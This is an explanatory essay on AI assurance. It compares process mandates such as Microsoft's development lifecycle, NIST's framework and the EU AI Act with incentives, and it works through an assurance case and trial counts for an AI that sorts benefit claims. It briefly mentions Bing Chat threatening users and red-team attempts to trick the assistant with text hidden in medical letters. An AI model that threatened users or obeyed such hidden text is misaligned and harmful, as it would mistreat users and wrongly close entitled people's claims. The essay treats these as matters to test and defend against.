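# Process mandates and incentives for assuring AI systems

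## What is AI assurance, and how does a mandate differ from an incentive?

AI assurance is justified confidence that an AI system will behave as its developer claims, together with the work that produces that confidence. Accountants have long assured financial statements, and engineers have long assured aircraft and medical devices. Governments and large buyers want the same for AI because they have to decide whether to let a system drive a car or run on a military network, and they can seldom judge it themselves.

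Governments and buyers have broadly two ways to get assurance. A government can impose a process mandate, which is a binding requirement to follow stated development practices, however the system turns out. Or a government or buyer can create an incentive, which is a benefit or penalty that depends on what the developer shows or achieves, and let the developer choose the practices.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes one of its definitions of assurance from an international standard: "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Whether confidence is justified depends on the system's trustworthiness, which the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation distinguished from trust in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). A buyer may trust a system that does not deserve it, or reject one that does and lose the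 use of good technology. To avoid both mistakes, somebody has to find out whether the system deserves trust and then convey the finding to people who cannot repeat the investigation. Developers, the firms that deploy AI and outside specialists can all do this work, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), though technical standards for what to check are still developing.

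### Claims and evidence

An online shop that says it "never bills a customer for an item she did not buy" is making a claim that a single wrong bill would refute. "Our shop is reliable" is hardly a claim, since nobody could say what would refute it.

The example comes from *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a National Academies report requested by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The committee that wrote it came from universities, the research and defence communities, and commercial software vendors. It considered agility (delivering software on time and adapting it quickly), assurance and incentives together because it attributed much of the gap between commercial and defence software to differences in what their developers stand to gain or lose.

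Evidence is whatever supports the claim. For the shop, engineers might put thousands of trial purchases through the system and compare the bills with the baskets. These tests help, but they leave most paths through the program untried, because the number of possible paths grows at least exponentially with the program's size. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, can analyze all the paths at once, but they raise false alarms and miss some errors. A mathematical proof covers every case that its model of the program includes.

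The engineers would also want to show that the code for advertisements and search results cannot interfere with the code for billing. If it cannot, they can build the advertising and search code to a lower standard without weakening the claim, but they also need evidence that the barrier between that code and the billing code works. The claim determines which evidence matters. Engineers call the structured argument that connects the evidence to the claim an assurance case.

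### Why a specification cannot contain assurance

Buyers of large systems usually write a specification, a list of what the system must do. An inspector can check a requirement like "encrypts messages" by sending a message, capturing it on the network and seeing whether it is readable. "Has no serious flaw" doesn't work as a requirement because no finite inspection could establish it. The National Academies committee concluded that security assurance "is not a functional property of a system", and that a specification therefore cannot reflect it.

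The Internet Worm of 1988 shows the difference between checking a system's features and assuring its security. One of the weaknesses it exploited was a small network service that copied input of any length into a fixed amount of memory. In ordinary use this caused at worst an occasional unexplained crash, so a check of the service's features would have found little wrong. Then an attacker deliberately sent it too much input, which helped bring down the early internet.

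The committee's statement is a little too strong. Engineers can specify some security properties precisely, such as that a system carries out commands only from authorised users, and they can sometimes prove that the code has those properties. An impressive example from the committee's own chapter is CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) whose central parts have been proved correct. Researchers spent about six years of processor time testing it with random programs. They found hundreds of bugs in mainstream compilers but only a handful in CompCert, all in an unproved part.

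But a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and the specification itself may be unsafe. If a service is specified to read a line of input and execute it, engineers can prove that it does exactly that, and it will still be dangerous. A correct implementation of a standard encryption method can also become insecure later, when somebody discovers that its running time reveals the key. So a buyer can write down the claim, but confidence in it has to come from work on the actual system, and that confidence applies only as of the date of the work.

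Defence buyers have often required contractors to carry out specific tasks, such as producing documents or running tests. When they required static analysis, they did not always make clear which errors the contractor had to fix. Tasks are easy to write into a contract and check off afterwards, which partly explains why process mandates appeal to buyers who cannot specify what they really want.

### Why AI is harder to assure

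An ordinary program consists of instructions that one engineer wrote and another can read. A neural network's code mostly describes how to combine numbers, and what the network does depends on its parameters, which may number in the billions and are set by an automatic training procedure. As the National Academies committee explained in its chapter on AI, a human auditor therefore cannot judge from the code whether the system is safe. The design and code reviews that software engineers have long relied on may yield little evidence either way.

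Testing also gives less assurance for neural networks, because a small change to a network's input can change its output a great deal. Attackers can craft changes that a person would not notice, and the same crafted input often causes errors in several networks trained on different data. A vision system might recognise ten thousand photographs of stop signs and fail on the next, even though it looks like the others to a person. Researchers have proved that particular networks resist such changes, but the methods are difficult to apply to large networks.

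AI products also keep changing as developers reconfigure them or feed them new data, and adjustments to training can make a model's results fluctuate wildly (Coglianese and Crum, 2025, *Leashes, not guardrails*). With ordinary software, a reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line and concentrate on what changed. But retraining a model can shift a huge number of parameters at once, and no reviewer can tell from those changes what the system will now do. Last month's test results may therefore describe a version that is no longer in use.

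Even stating the claim that assurance should support is harder for general-purpose AI. Testers can evaluate an AI-assisted brake the same way as any other brake, but they have no equivalent test for a general-purpose chatbot because nobody can list in advance everything people will use it for.

The National Academies committee declined to recommend how defence programmes should use AI, both because the technology was moving too fast for solid and specific advice and because the committee expected its general advice to hold however AI developed. For example, it advised buyers to prefer automatically verified evidence to documents that people vet by hand. The committee asked the Pentagon to sponsor a separate study.

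The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second holds only in part. Automatic evidence is at least as valuable for a system that changes every few weeks as for one that does not. The committee also found that assurance practices for human-written software apply to AI-enhanced software. But it acknowledged that an auditor learns very little about a trained network from reading the code, which is one of the main practices. Each lesson from defence software therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to AI.

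### What is asked for, and how it is pressed

Arguments about AI rules often conflate two choices. The first is whether a government or buyer asks the developer to follow certain practices or to produce results and evidence about the system. The second is whether it imposes that request as a legal duty, backed by a penalty, or encourages it with a reward the developer is free to forgo. The choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

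A process mandate is a legal duty to follow certain practices. For example, Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. A firm that skips the process breaks the rule even if its system never harms anyone.

A law can also require evidence. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety case (an assurance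 case about safety), its safety management and its monitoring of vehicles in service, according to a session report on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The rules also mandate a practice, since manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, but a manufacturer with good practices must still show that its vehicle is safe enough.

Incentives can reward firms for following a process. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements*, a company can obtain an affirmative defence if it keeps and follows a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to an industry-recognised framework. An affirmative defence is a legal argument that can defeat a claim even if the alleged facts are true. Ohio does not require anyone to have such a programme, and a company seeking the defence does not have to show that its programme has ever stopped an intrusion.

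Google has used a similar reward internally. Its security team built a common library for controlling access to cloud services, and teams got through security reviews faster if automated checks confirmed that they had used it correctly. Teams that chose another approach faced extra reviews and later launches, and their engineers risked losing bonuses.

The remaining combination is an incentive based on results. Amazon sells cloud computing under service-level agreements, contract terms that set a minimum level of performance, such as the share of time a service is available, and a penalty for missing it. Customers can pay more for a higher level, and Amazon decides how to meet it. The National Academies committee credited these agreements with part of the company's early lead in the market. Availability is an easy case because buyer and seller can both measure it every month. The risk of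 a rare, catastrophic failure can't be measured that way, so a buyer who wants to reward low risk has to reward evidence about it instead.

Mandates and incentives can be hard to tell apart. If a government buys only from vendors that follow a certain practice, a vendor can lawfully refuse and sell elsewhere. But a contractor whose only customer is the defence ministry has little real choice, so the condition affects it much as a mandate would.

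Keeping the two choices separate matters because the usual debate compares practices that the law requires with evidence that earns a reward, and these differ in both respects. If developers under the second arrangement built safer systems, the comparison would not show whether the evidence or the reward was responsible. A critic's objection to checklists is not a reason to oppose a law that demands evidence of safety. Incentives can also reward practices, as the Ohio legislature chose to do.

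The everyday labels for types of rule are muddled. "Performance-based", for instance, can mean that a firm must reach a set outcome or that it must run a management programme. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 National Academies study of safety rules in high-hazard industries, offers a more precise scheme. It sorts rules by whether they command an action (means) or an outcome (ends), and by whether they aim at one contributor to a problem (micro) or at the whole problem (macro). An order to install a particular type of valve is micro-means, and a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions is micro-ends. A duty to set up and run a safety management programme is macro-means, the category that includes management-based regulation, in which firms must manage their risks but choose their own methods. A general duty to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards is macro-ends,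 as is liability for harm after the event. Coglianese and Crum applied the scheme to AI. The "guardrails" that politicians call for are micro-means or micro-ends rules, but they think AI is too varied and changeable to rely mainly on such rules, so they favour macro-means. A process mandate can therefore leave engineers very little freedom, as an order about one valve does, or a great deal, as a general order to manage risk does. Rules that demand evidence fit the scheme less neatly. The 2018 study listed safety case regulation under macro-means, presumably because making the case is something a firm does, yet under the new driverless rules the manufacturer's case also has to establish an outcome. The scheme covers only binding commands, so it leaves out Ohio's legal defence and Amazon's contracts.

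## What do process mandates require, and what is the case for them?

Process mandates range from a company's rules for its own programmers to a law that applies to every firm selling a certain kind of AI. One of the most influential began inside Microsoft, and the US government later borrowed much of it.

### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread across computers running Windows. Code Red alone infected 300,000 machines in 14 hours, and customers complained to Microsoft. In January 2002 Bill Gates emailed employees telling them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The Windows team then spent two months almost entirely on finding vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. After about nine months of follow-up work, Microsoft released Windows Server 2003. In 2004, according to the National Academies committee,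 the company turned these efforts into a standing procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL).

Microsoft required the SDL for any product it expected to handle personal or sensitive information, run inside an organisation, or connect to a network. Few products were exempt. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) gives games for very young children as an example, and even those were not allowed to interfere with the security of the system they ran on.

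Before anyone wrote code, a product team had to ask Microsoft's central security group for an adviser, called a "security buddy", who told the team which security milestones it had to reach before release. During design, the team carried out threat modelling. For each component, engineers listed what an attacker might want and how he could reach it, estimated the likelihood of harm, and chose countermeasures. For a component that stores passwords, they might decide to encrypt the passwords and review one section of code with special care. They also had to list the features exposed to attack by default and question every addition.

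While writing the code, engineers followed coding standards, ran static analysis tools and reviewed one another's work. They also used fuzzing, feeding the program malformed input to see whether it failed. Once the product was complete enough for outside users to try, the team did another round of reviews and tests, which included code from earlier versions.

The central group carried out a Final Security Review two to six months before the product was finished. Its staff interviewed the team and re-examined bugs that the team had dismissed as harmless. For major releases, they also tried to break into the product. If they found a pattern of flaws, the team had to fix them and go back to the earlier step that should have caught them. After release, engineers investigated the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported and used what they learned to improve the tools and the process.

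The product teams did most of this work themselves. The central group wrote the requirements, supplied tools and advice, ran the compulsory annual training and conducted the final review. Some early security programmes had instead relied on separate teams to run the tools and report back. The National Academies committee found that this arrangement lengthened development and led vendors to release vulnerable code with a promise to fix it in the next update, which they sometimes didn't keep.

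The early results looked good. In the 320 days after each product's release, Microsoft issued 40 security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows 2000 Server and 9 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of more than three-quarters. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) reported a later count of 62 bulletins against 24, a fall of about three-fifths. In *A Decade of SDL*, Microsoft later cited fuzz tests by an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, that also showed fewer vulnerabilities.

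These counts are rough evidence. Microsoft had used a different severity scale for Windows 2000, and critics objected that the comparison was unfair. Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had re-rated the older bulletins by the newer rules. That made the counts comparable, but Microsoft did the rating itself and had the most to gain from the result. The number of bulletins also depends on how hard outsiders look for flaws. Lipner and Howard themselves called it "premature" to make conclusive claims, although later in the same paper they concluded that the SDL was effective.

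Timing is a bigger problem with using the figures to support mandates. Windows Server 2003 came out the year before the SDL became compulsory, and its developers had used most, but not all, of the SDL's practices. The figures therefore support the practices as carried out by a team whose top management had cleared its schedule for them. They don't show what happens when someone orders a reluctant team to follow the same practices. In *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, Lipner (2019) attributed the SDL's success largely to the responsible group's focus on enabling secure development rather than measuring compliance, and to Microsoft developers' acceptance that security was critically important. A government that mandates the same practices can't legislate either of these conditions.

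### The Secure Software Development Framework and its attestation

Microsoft published its practices in 2004, and other large vendors soon began to imitate them. NIST drew on this common stock for its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which it first released in 2020. The framework has four groups of practices:

- **Prepare the organisation:** assign security roles, train staff and make security part of the ordinary workflow.
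- **Protect the software:** guard the source code and the development environment against intruders and tampering.
- **Produce well-secured software:** design, write and test the code so that it contains few vulnerabilities.
- **Respond to vulnerabilities:** find and fix flaws in released software, and prevent similar ones.

The second group deals with a danger that received less attention in the original SDL. One example is the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, in which intruders slipped malicious code into updates of a network-management product that US agencies used. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the attack led the government to require vendors of commercial software to attest, on a form from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, that they followed a set of practices from the SSDF. The requirement came from Executive Order 14028,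 which President Biden signed in May 2021.

The form covered only some of the SSDF's practices, and vendors did not have to enclose evidence that they followed them. Software that federal agencies developed themselves was exempt. According to the National Academies committee, the exemption also appeared to cover software that contractors wrote specially for an agency, so a contractor writing code for a weapon might not have to attest, even though a company selling office software to the Pentagon did. The agency could still require the contractor to follow the SSDF by writing it into the contract.

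The government-wide requirement ended on 23 January 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), rescinded the two memoranda that had imposed it. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and develop assurance policies that match their own risks. They may keep using the form, but a vendor now has to sign it only if a particular agency asks. OMB also left the SSDF in place as guidance.

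OMB called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security, ignored insecure hardware, and distracted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs. Steve Lipner, the co-author of Microsoft's 2005 paper, disagreed. He now directs SAFECode, a non-profit that software vendors set up to share secure development practices. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he argued that a firm with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the SSDF already, and that the form only required it to say so. If each agency writes its own requirements instead, vendors will spend time preparing a different package for each one.

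Lipner is probably right about the vendors he represents. A smaller vendor without a security programme would have to build one before it could honestly sign, which costs much more than signing. But getting such vendors to build one was a major purpose of the requirement. Neither OMB nor Lipner offered data on whether the practices were "unproven".

### Approval by listed controls

The US defence department instead requires finished systems to pass certification testing against NIST's Risk Management Framework. The framework centres on controls, which are listed security features and operating practices such as restricting access, reviewing audit logs and keeping antimalware software up to date. If a system passes, the department grants it an authorization to operate, without which it cannot be fully operational. The department must repeat the process periodically and after any major modification.

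The SDL covers how engineers build software, whereas this approval mostly covers which security features the finished system has and how people operate it. A system can therefore pass even if it contains the kind of coding error that the Internet Worm exploited. Requiring renewal after a major modification makes sense for a system that changes every few years, but it's much harder to apply to an AI system that is retrained every month, because somebody has to decide whether each retraining counts as major.

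### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act imposes its heaviest process duties on two kinds of "high-risk" system. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product they cover, such as a toy or a medical device. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the firm that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name.

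Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them and test the system until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 10 requires the firm to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose, and to examine them for bias. The firm may need data on applicants' ethnicity or health to do this, and the 2026 amendments allow it to process such data only when strictly necessary.

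The firm must also write technical documentation before it sells the system and keep it up to date (Article 11). Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling and incident reports, with named responsibilities for managers and staff. Other articles require automatic logs, instructions for users, provision for human oversight, and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The firm then assesses whether it has met the requirements and declares that it has. It can do the assessment alone for most uses on the Annex III list, but some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body. The firm must keep the documentation for ten years.

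Most of these duties concern what the provider does and records. The accuracy requirement and the test of acceptable remaining risk concern the system itself, but the Act doesn't state how accurate a hiring tool must be or how much risk is acceptable. The provider makes those judgements first, guided by technical standards.

Those standards are late, so none of these duties applies yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. EU legislators blamed the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more expensive than they expected. They also extended a simplified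 form of quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. If a firm has lawfully sold one unit of a model, it can keep selling units of the same design. Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption spares firms from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old design even when a redesign would be safer.

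The delay points to a difference in how the AI Act and the American framework were developed. Microsoft's engineers tried out their practices before the company made them compulsory, and NIST collected practices that vendors already used. EU legislators wrote the duties first and left others to work out much of the technical detail. They had some reason to do so, because AI developers had no settled practices to collect.

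### The case for mandates

Buyers and regulators must decide before they can observe the outcome. Lipner and Howard acknowledged that it is very difficult to measure software security reliably. Microsoft relied on substitutes, such as how many engineers had received training and how often outsiders found vulnerabilities after release. The vulnerability count is more informative, but it is available only after customers have installed the product. An inspector can check before release whether a developer modelled threats or tested for misuse.

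A test at the end cannot replace that earlier work. Microsoft's security group considered attempts to break into a finished product much less thorough than threat modelling, code review, automated tools and fuzzing. It ranked threat modelling first, although bug counts understated its value because good threat modelling prevents flaws from being written. A buyer who rewarded only the number of flaws found and fixed would therefore undervalue threat modelling.

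Mandates can also set a minimum standard for developers who would otherwise do little. Microsoft acted because its customers complained, but many customers cannot tell secure code from insecure code, and a vendor may lose nothing by neglecting security. The National Academies committee credited the 2021 executive order with leading more vendors to adopt secure development processes and vendors in general to apply them more rigorously. Many vendors decided to meet the whole SSDF although the form covered only part of it. The committee gave no figures for these effects, but one would expect them when a very large customer makes a demand.

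Common practices make skills and records easier to share. Microsoft had to train its engineers every year partly because new computer science graduates generally did not know how to write secure software. In the defence department, the committee found that each programme it heard from seemed to choose its own security tools and decide which errors its developers must fix. The programmes exchanged advice informally and did not appear to know that the department has a centre for providing it. With one framework, engineers could use the same skills when they moved between programmes, and officials could compare the programmes' results.

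Finally, a required process leaves records. If the hiring software turns out to reject disabled applicants, a regulator can ask for the provider's risk assessment and see whether anyone considered this risk and what they did about it. Without a duty to keep such records, the provider could say nobody could have known.

### Process rules as a source of evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, took this last point further. They were responding to politicians and researchers who wanted strong evidence of AI's harms before governments adopted far-reaching rules. They distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process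 rule.

They argued that poor understanding of AI's risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They proposed 15 goals. For example, developers would register their most advanced systems with the government, assess the risks, pay for outside assessments, monitor systems after release and report serious incidents. A government can require these steps without knowing in advance which risks are real.

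Casper and colleagues also argued that, without such rules, firms have a reason to avoid writing about dangers. Lawyers commonly warn companies that an engineer's email about a design fault can help the other side in a lawsuit. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem, since a firm can publish only what flatters it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted courts to be able to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that doing less than its peers could count against a firm. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined, including the EU and the United States, had given courts that power.

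Several of the 15 goals require less than a process mandate like the SDL does. For instance, a developer would have to document whether it has a procedure for shutting down its system, but it could comply by writing that it has none. This makes the rules easier to follow. It also makes them a good way to learn how developers differ, if the developers answer honestly.

Casper and colleagues considered the burden of some extra paperwork "practically negligible" next to the large risks of AI, and pointed out that leading developers had already promised to do the most demanding items. But the paperwork is justified only if it helps to reduce those risks, and OMB complained that the paperwork for the software attestation took effort away from security. Lawyers can also advise engineers to keep their risk assessments bland, much as they once advised them not to write the email. The proposal therefore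 depends on outsiders who can read the documents critically and find out what they omit. With such readers, the argument for starting with process rules is convincing, because a government that does nothing to produce evidence may wait a long time for it.

### Does following the practice lower the risk?

Following a required practice shows that a developer made an effort, but showing that the effort made the system safer requires evidence about the system itself. A 2007 National Research Council report criticised many certification standards for examining how developers built software without connecting the benefits of that process to the properties the software needed to have.

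There is good evidence for some practices. A memory-safe programming language largely prevents a program from reading or writing memory outside its permitted area, the kind of flaw behind the Internet Worm. As Google's Android team moved its new code to such languages, memory flaws fell from 76 to 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities over six years. The committee reported that the total number of vulnerabilities also fell, so the share did not shrink merely because other flaws became more common. It is also clear why these languages work, since they block the faulty operation even when the programmer is careless. A government would have solid grounds for requiring memory-safe languages for new code.

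The record of the older practices is more mixed. For decades, developers tried to avoid memory flaws through careful coding, analysis tools and testing, all of which the SDL required. In 2021, the team behind Google's Chromium browser still attributed more than 70 percent of its security vulnerabilities to memory flaws, and Microsoft reported a similar pattern in its own products. The older practices may well have reduced the total number of flaws, as Microsoft's bulletin counts suggest, but memory flaws remained the largest class even after skilled engineers had applied those practices for years.

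Little of this evidence applies to AI, because several of the SDL's main steps depend on reading code. The AI Act's data requirements are sensible, but a provider could document a representative data set and still sell a hiring tool that ranks applicants badly. An unproven practice may still be worth requiring if it is cheap and the alternative is to do nothing. Whoever requires it should then measure whether it works and change it if it doesn't. Microsoft could do this quickly because the group that investigated vulnerabilities also wrote the rules, whereas the EU needed a new regulation just to move the AI Act's dates.

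### One framework in place of several

The National Academies committee recommended the SSDF for defence software. It asked the Pentagon to revise its instruction on buying software so that security assurance would be based on adherence to the framework, and to remove from the authorization to operate any compliance demand that conflicts with the SSDF or duplicates it. The committee wanted the same requirements to apply to contractors and in-house teams, which would end the exemption for software built by or for the department.

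It gave practical reasons for removing the duplicates. When several authorities each have their own requirements, developers prepare nearly identical information in different formats and build special tools to produce it, and some questions are not covered by any authority. Adopting the framework industry already used would also make it easier to find engineers who knew it.

Removing duplicate demands saves engineers' time whether or not the SSDF makes software safer, so this half of the recommendation is easy to accept. The case for the SSDF itself is weaker. The committee cited the "adoption and success" of the framework and its predecessors in industry. Vendors have clearly adopted it, but much of the evidence of success comes from their own experience, such as Microsoft's bulletin counts. The framework is still a reasonable choice for the Pentagon, whose contractors often had no comparable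 process.

In January 2026, however, OMB invited each agency to write its own requirements, which makes a common standard less likely. Agencies could still converge if they all chose the SSDF, as Lipner urged. He noted that the Pentagon had already adopted it in a guidebook for its software teams.

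## What does an evidence-backed claim about AI risk consist of?

Suppose a public agency is buying an AI assistant to sort claims for a disability benefit. The assistant reads each claim and its medical letters, then either passes the claim to a caseworker or closes it as invalid. The supplier can show that it follows a respected development framework, but the agency mainly wants to know how often the assistant will turn away someone entitled to the benefit. The supplier says the assistant closes a valid claim less than once in 1,000 cases.

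Settling the matter requires both test results and an explanation of why those tests bear on this agency's claimants. An assurance case provides the explanation. Its author breaks a top claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each, and argues that the sub-claims together establish the top claim. The author also states the argument's assumptions and, in a good case, records the doubts people have raised and the answers to them.

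### Judging the product directly

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to industries such as energy and transport, where assurance used to mean following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the first structured safety cases to the 1970s. These required developers to explain how the design and the tests combined to make a system safe. In the 1990s engineers began to break this explanation into explicit claims supported by evidence.

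The 2007 National Research Council report proposed something similar for software. Developers would deliver each system with a "dependability case", a rigorous argument that the software had certain key properties, supported by evidence that others could audit. The report called this approach direct because the argument starts from the properties the software must have rather than the process that produced it.

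The report gave much less help with building such a case. It pointed out that developers were relying on tests to show more reliability than tests can, since software that works on one input may fail on a very similar one. It favored evidence that a machine could produce and check, but the tools of the time could not handle large systems, so it fell back on people reading the code and justifying it. As the National Academies committee observed in 2025, this manual review is slow and error-prone. It can also turn approval into something like a court case, with advocates, expert witnesses and a verdict too unpredictable for a supplier to plan a budget or delivery date around.

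The committee thought the tools had improved enough to try again. Mathematical proof had become more automated, fast memory-safe languages were available, and cloud software could rigorously keep one program from interfering with another. The committee recommended that DARPA fund research on assurance cases and try them in pilot projects.

### Breaking the claim down

The supplier's claim is still too vague to test, because "1,000 cases" could mean all applications or only the valid ones. If a third of applications are invalid, one wrong closure per 1,000 applications is one per 667 valid claims. The agency is concerned about the people entitled to the benefit, so a case should mean a valid claim. The top claim then becomes "Version 4 of the assistant, sorting disability claims at this agency, closes fewer than one in 1,000 valid claims."

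An assistant that never closed an application would satisfy this claim. The agency therefore needs a second claim about how many invalid applications the assistant closes. The second claim is easier to test because missing an invalid application wastes only some of a caseworker's time.

The claim about wrong closures breaks down into six sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The test claims resemble the claims the agency will receive. | A random sample of last year's claims, compared with current ones by medical condition, language and length |
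| The answer key correctly separates valid claims from invalid ones. | Decisions by two caseworkers who worked separately and did not see the assistant's output, corrected by the results of appeals |
| The assistant wrongly closed no more test claims than the plan allowed. | The complete test log, including abandoned runs |
| The agency will run the version that the supplier tested. | A digital fingerprint of the model file, and records of its settings and instructions |
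| Nobody can easily trick the assistant into closing a valid claim. | Attempts by hired testers to do so, for example with text hidden in a medical letter |
| The agency will notice if the failure rate rises. | A monthly sample of closed claims that caseworkers re-examine |

The argument also depends on these six sub-claims being enough. Bloomfield and Rushby call a statement of this kind a side claim, and they want evidence for it too, much like the hazard analysis that safety engineers do. Someone at the agency would have to look for other ways a valid claim could be closed. For instance, the assistant might run out of time on a very long file, and the agency's software might treat the missing answer as a closure. If so, the case needs a seventh sub-claim.

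The case lists other conditions as assumptions, for example that the eligibility rules stay the same and that scanned letters arrive complete. With these written down, the agency knows it has to reopen the case if one of them no longer holds.

The answer key deserves particular scrutiny because errors in it can hide the assistant's errors. If a caseworker wrongly rejects one valid claim in 200, she would mark 15 out of 3,000 valid claims as invalid, and those would drop out of the test. They are probably the hard ones, so the assistant may well close them too. If it closed all 15 and no other valid claims, the log would show no failures, although the assistant had wrongly closed one valid claim in 200, five times the limit. A second caseworker and the appeal results would catch some of these errors, though probably not all.

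### How many trials the claim needs

If an assistant fails at rate p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the chance of getting through 3,000 trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if the assistant handles 3,000 valid claims without wrongly closing any, either its failure rate is below one in 1,000 or it got a result that had at most about a 5 percent chance of happening. Statisticians call one in 1,000 the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures in n trials, the bound is about 3/n.

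How likely the supplier's claim is to be true depends on both the test result and how plausible the claim was before the test, so the result does not mean that the claim is 95 percent likely to be true.

Failures raise the number of trials needed. With one failure, the supplier needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim, and with two it needs about 6,300. The numbers grow in proportion as the permitted failure rate falls:

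| Claimed limit on failures | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.74 million | 6.3 million |

A good assistant can easily fail the shortest test, which requires 3,000 trials without a failure. An assistant that wrongly closes a valid claim once in 3,000 cases has a third of the error rate the supplier promised, yet it has only a 37 percent chance of passing. If the supplier instead plans 6,300 trials and allows up to two failures, the same assistant has a 65 percent chance. The supplier pays for about twice as many trials but is less likely to lose the sale through bad luck.

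The supplier has to choose the plan before testing starts. If it stops at 3,000 trials with no failures, but extends the test to 4,740 after one failure and to 6,300 after two, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 9 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

A supplier may prefer to claim that its assistant is no worse than the staff it replaces. If caseworkers are known to reject one valid claim in 200, about 600 trials without a failure would be enough to show this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often argue for AI systems this way, and that many of the existing systems they use for comparison were never formally certified. The agency might find that its caseworkers are a poor standard for judging the assistant.

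### Rarer and graver failures

Most people whose claims the assistant wrongly closes can appeal, but a terminally ill person may die before the appeal is heard. The agency might therefore want to limit wrongful closures to one in 100,000 for terminally ill claimants. Showing that the assistant meets this limit would take 300,000 trials with such claims, and if the agency receives 2,000 a year, it would need 150 years to collect them.

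Small groups are hard to test even when the limit stays at one in 1,000. If 2 percent of claimants write in a minority language, a random sample of 3,000 claims includes about 60 of theirs. If there are no failures among those 60, the agency can conclude only that the group's failure rate is probably below 5 percent. To support the one-in-1,000 limit for this group, the agency would have to test 3,000 of its claims.

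For the most serious failures, the supplier needs a different kind of argument. It could add a simple rule, outside the AI model, that sends every claim with a terminal diagnosis to a caseworker. Engineers can check such a short rule thoroughly, and perhaps even prove it correct. The agency would then need evidence that the diagnosis is recorded reliably on the form, which is much easier to check than how a neural network will treat a rare case.

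Buhl and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale when they sketched a safety case for a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). Their example allowed at most a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to support that limit. They instead used an inability argument, which is that the model cannot cause harm on that scale even if it tries. Experts decide which capabilities would be dangerous enough to matter, and testers then try to show that the model lacks them.

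The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, offered only as an illustration, also allowed for the model to improve after the tests. It assumed that users would find better ways of prompting the model for a year, and that somebody might train it further. Once the model had improved by more than this allowance, the developer would have to write a new case. An inability argument becomes harder to make as models improve. A developer whose model has the dangerous capability must show instead that its safeguards work or that the model will not use the capability to cause catastrophic harm.

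### Looking for doubts

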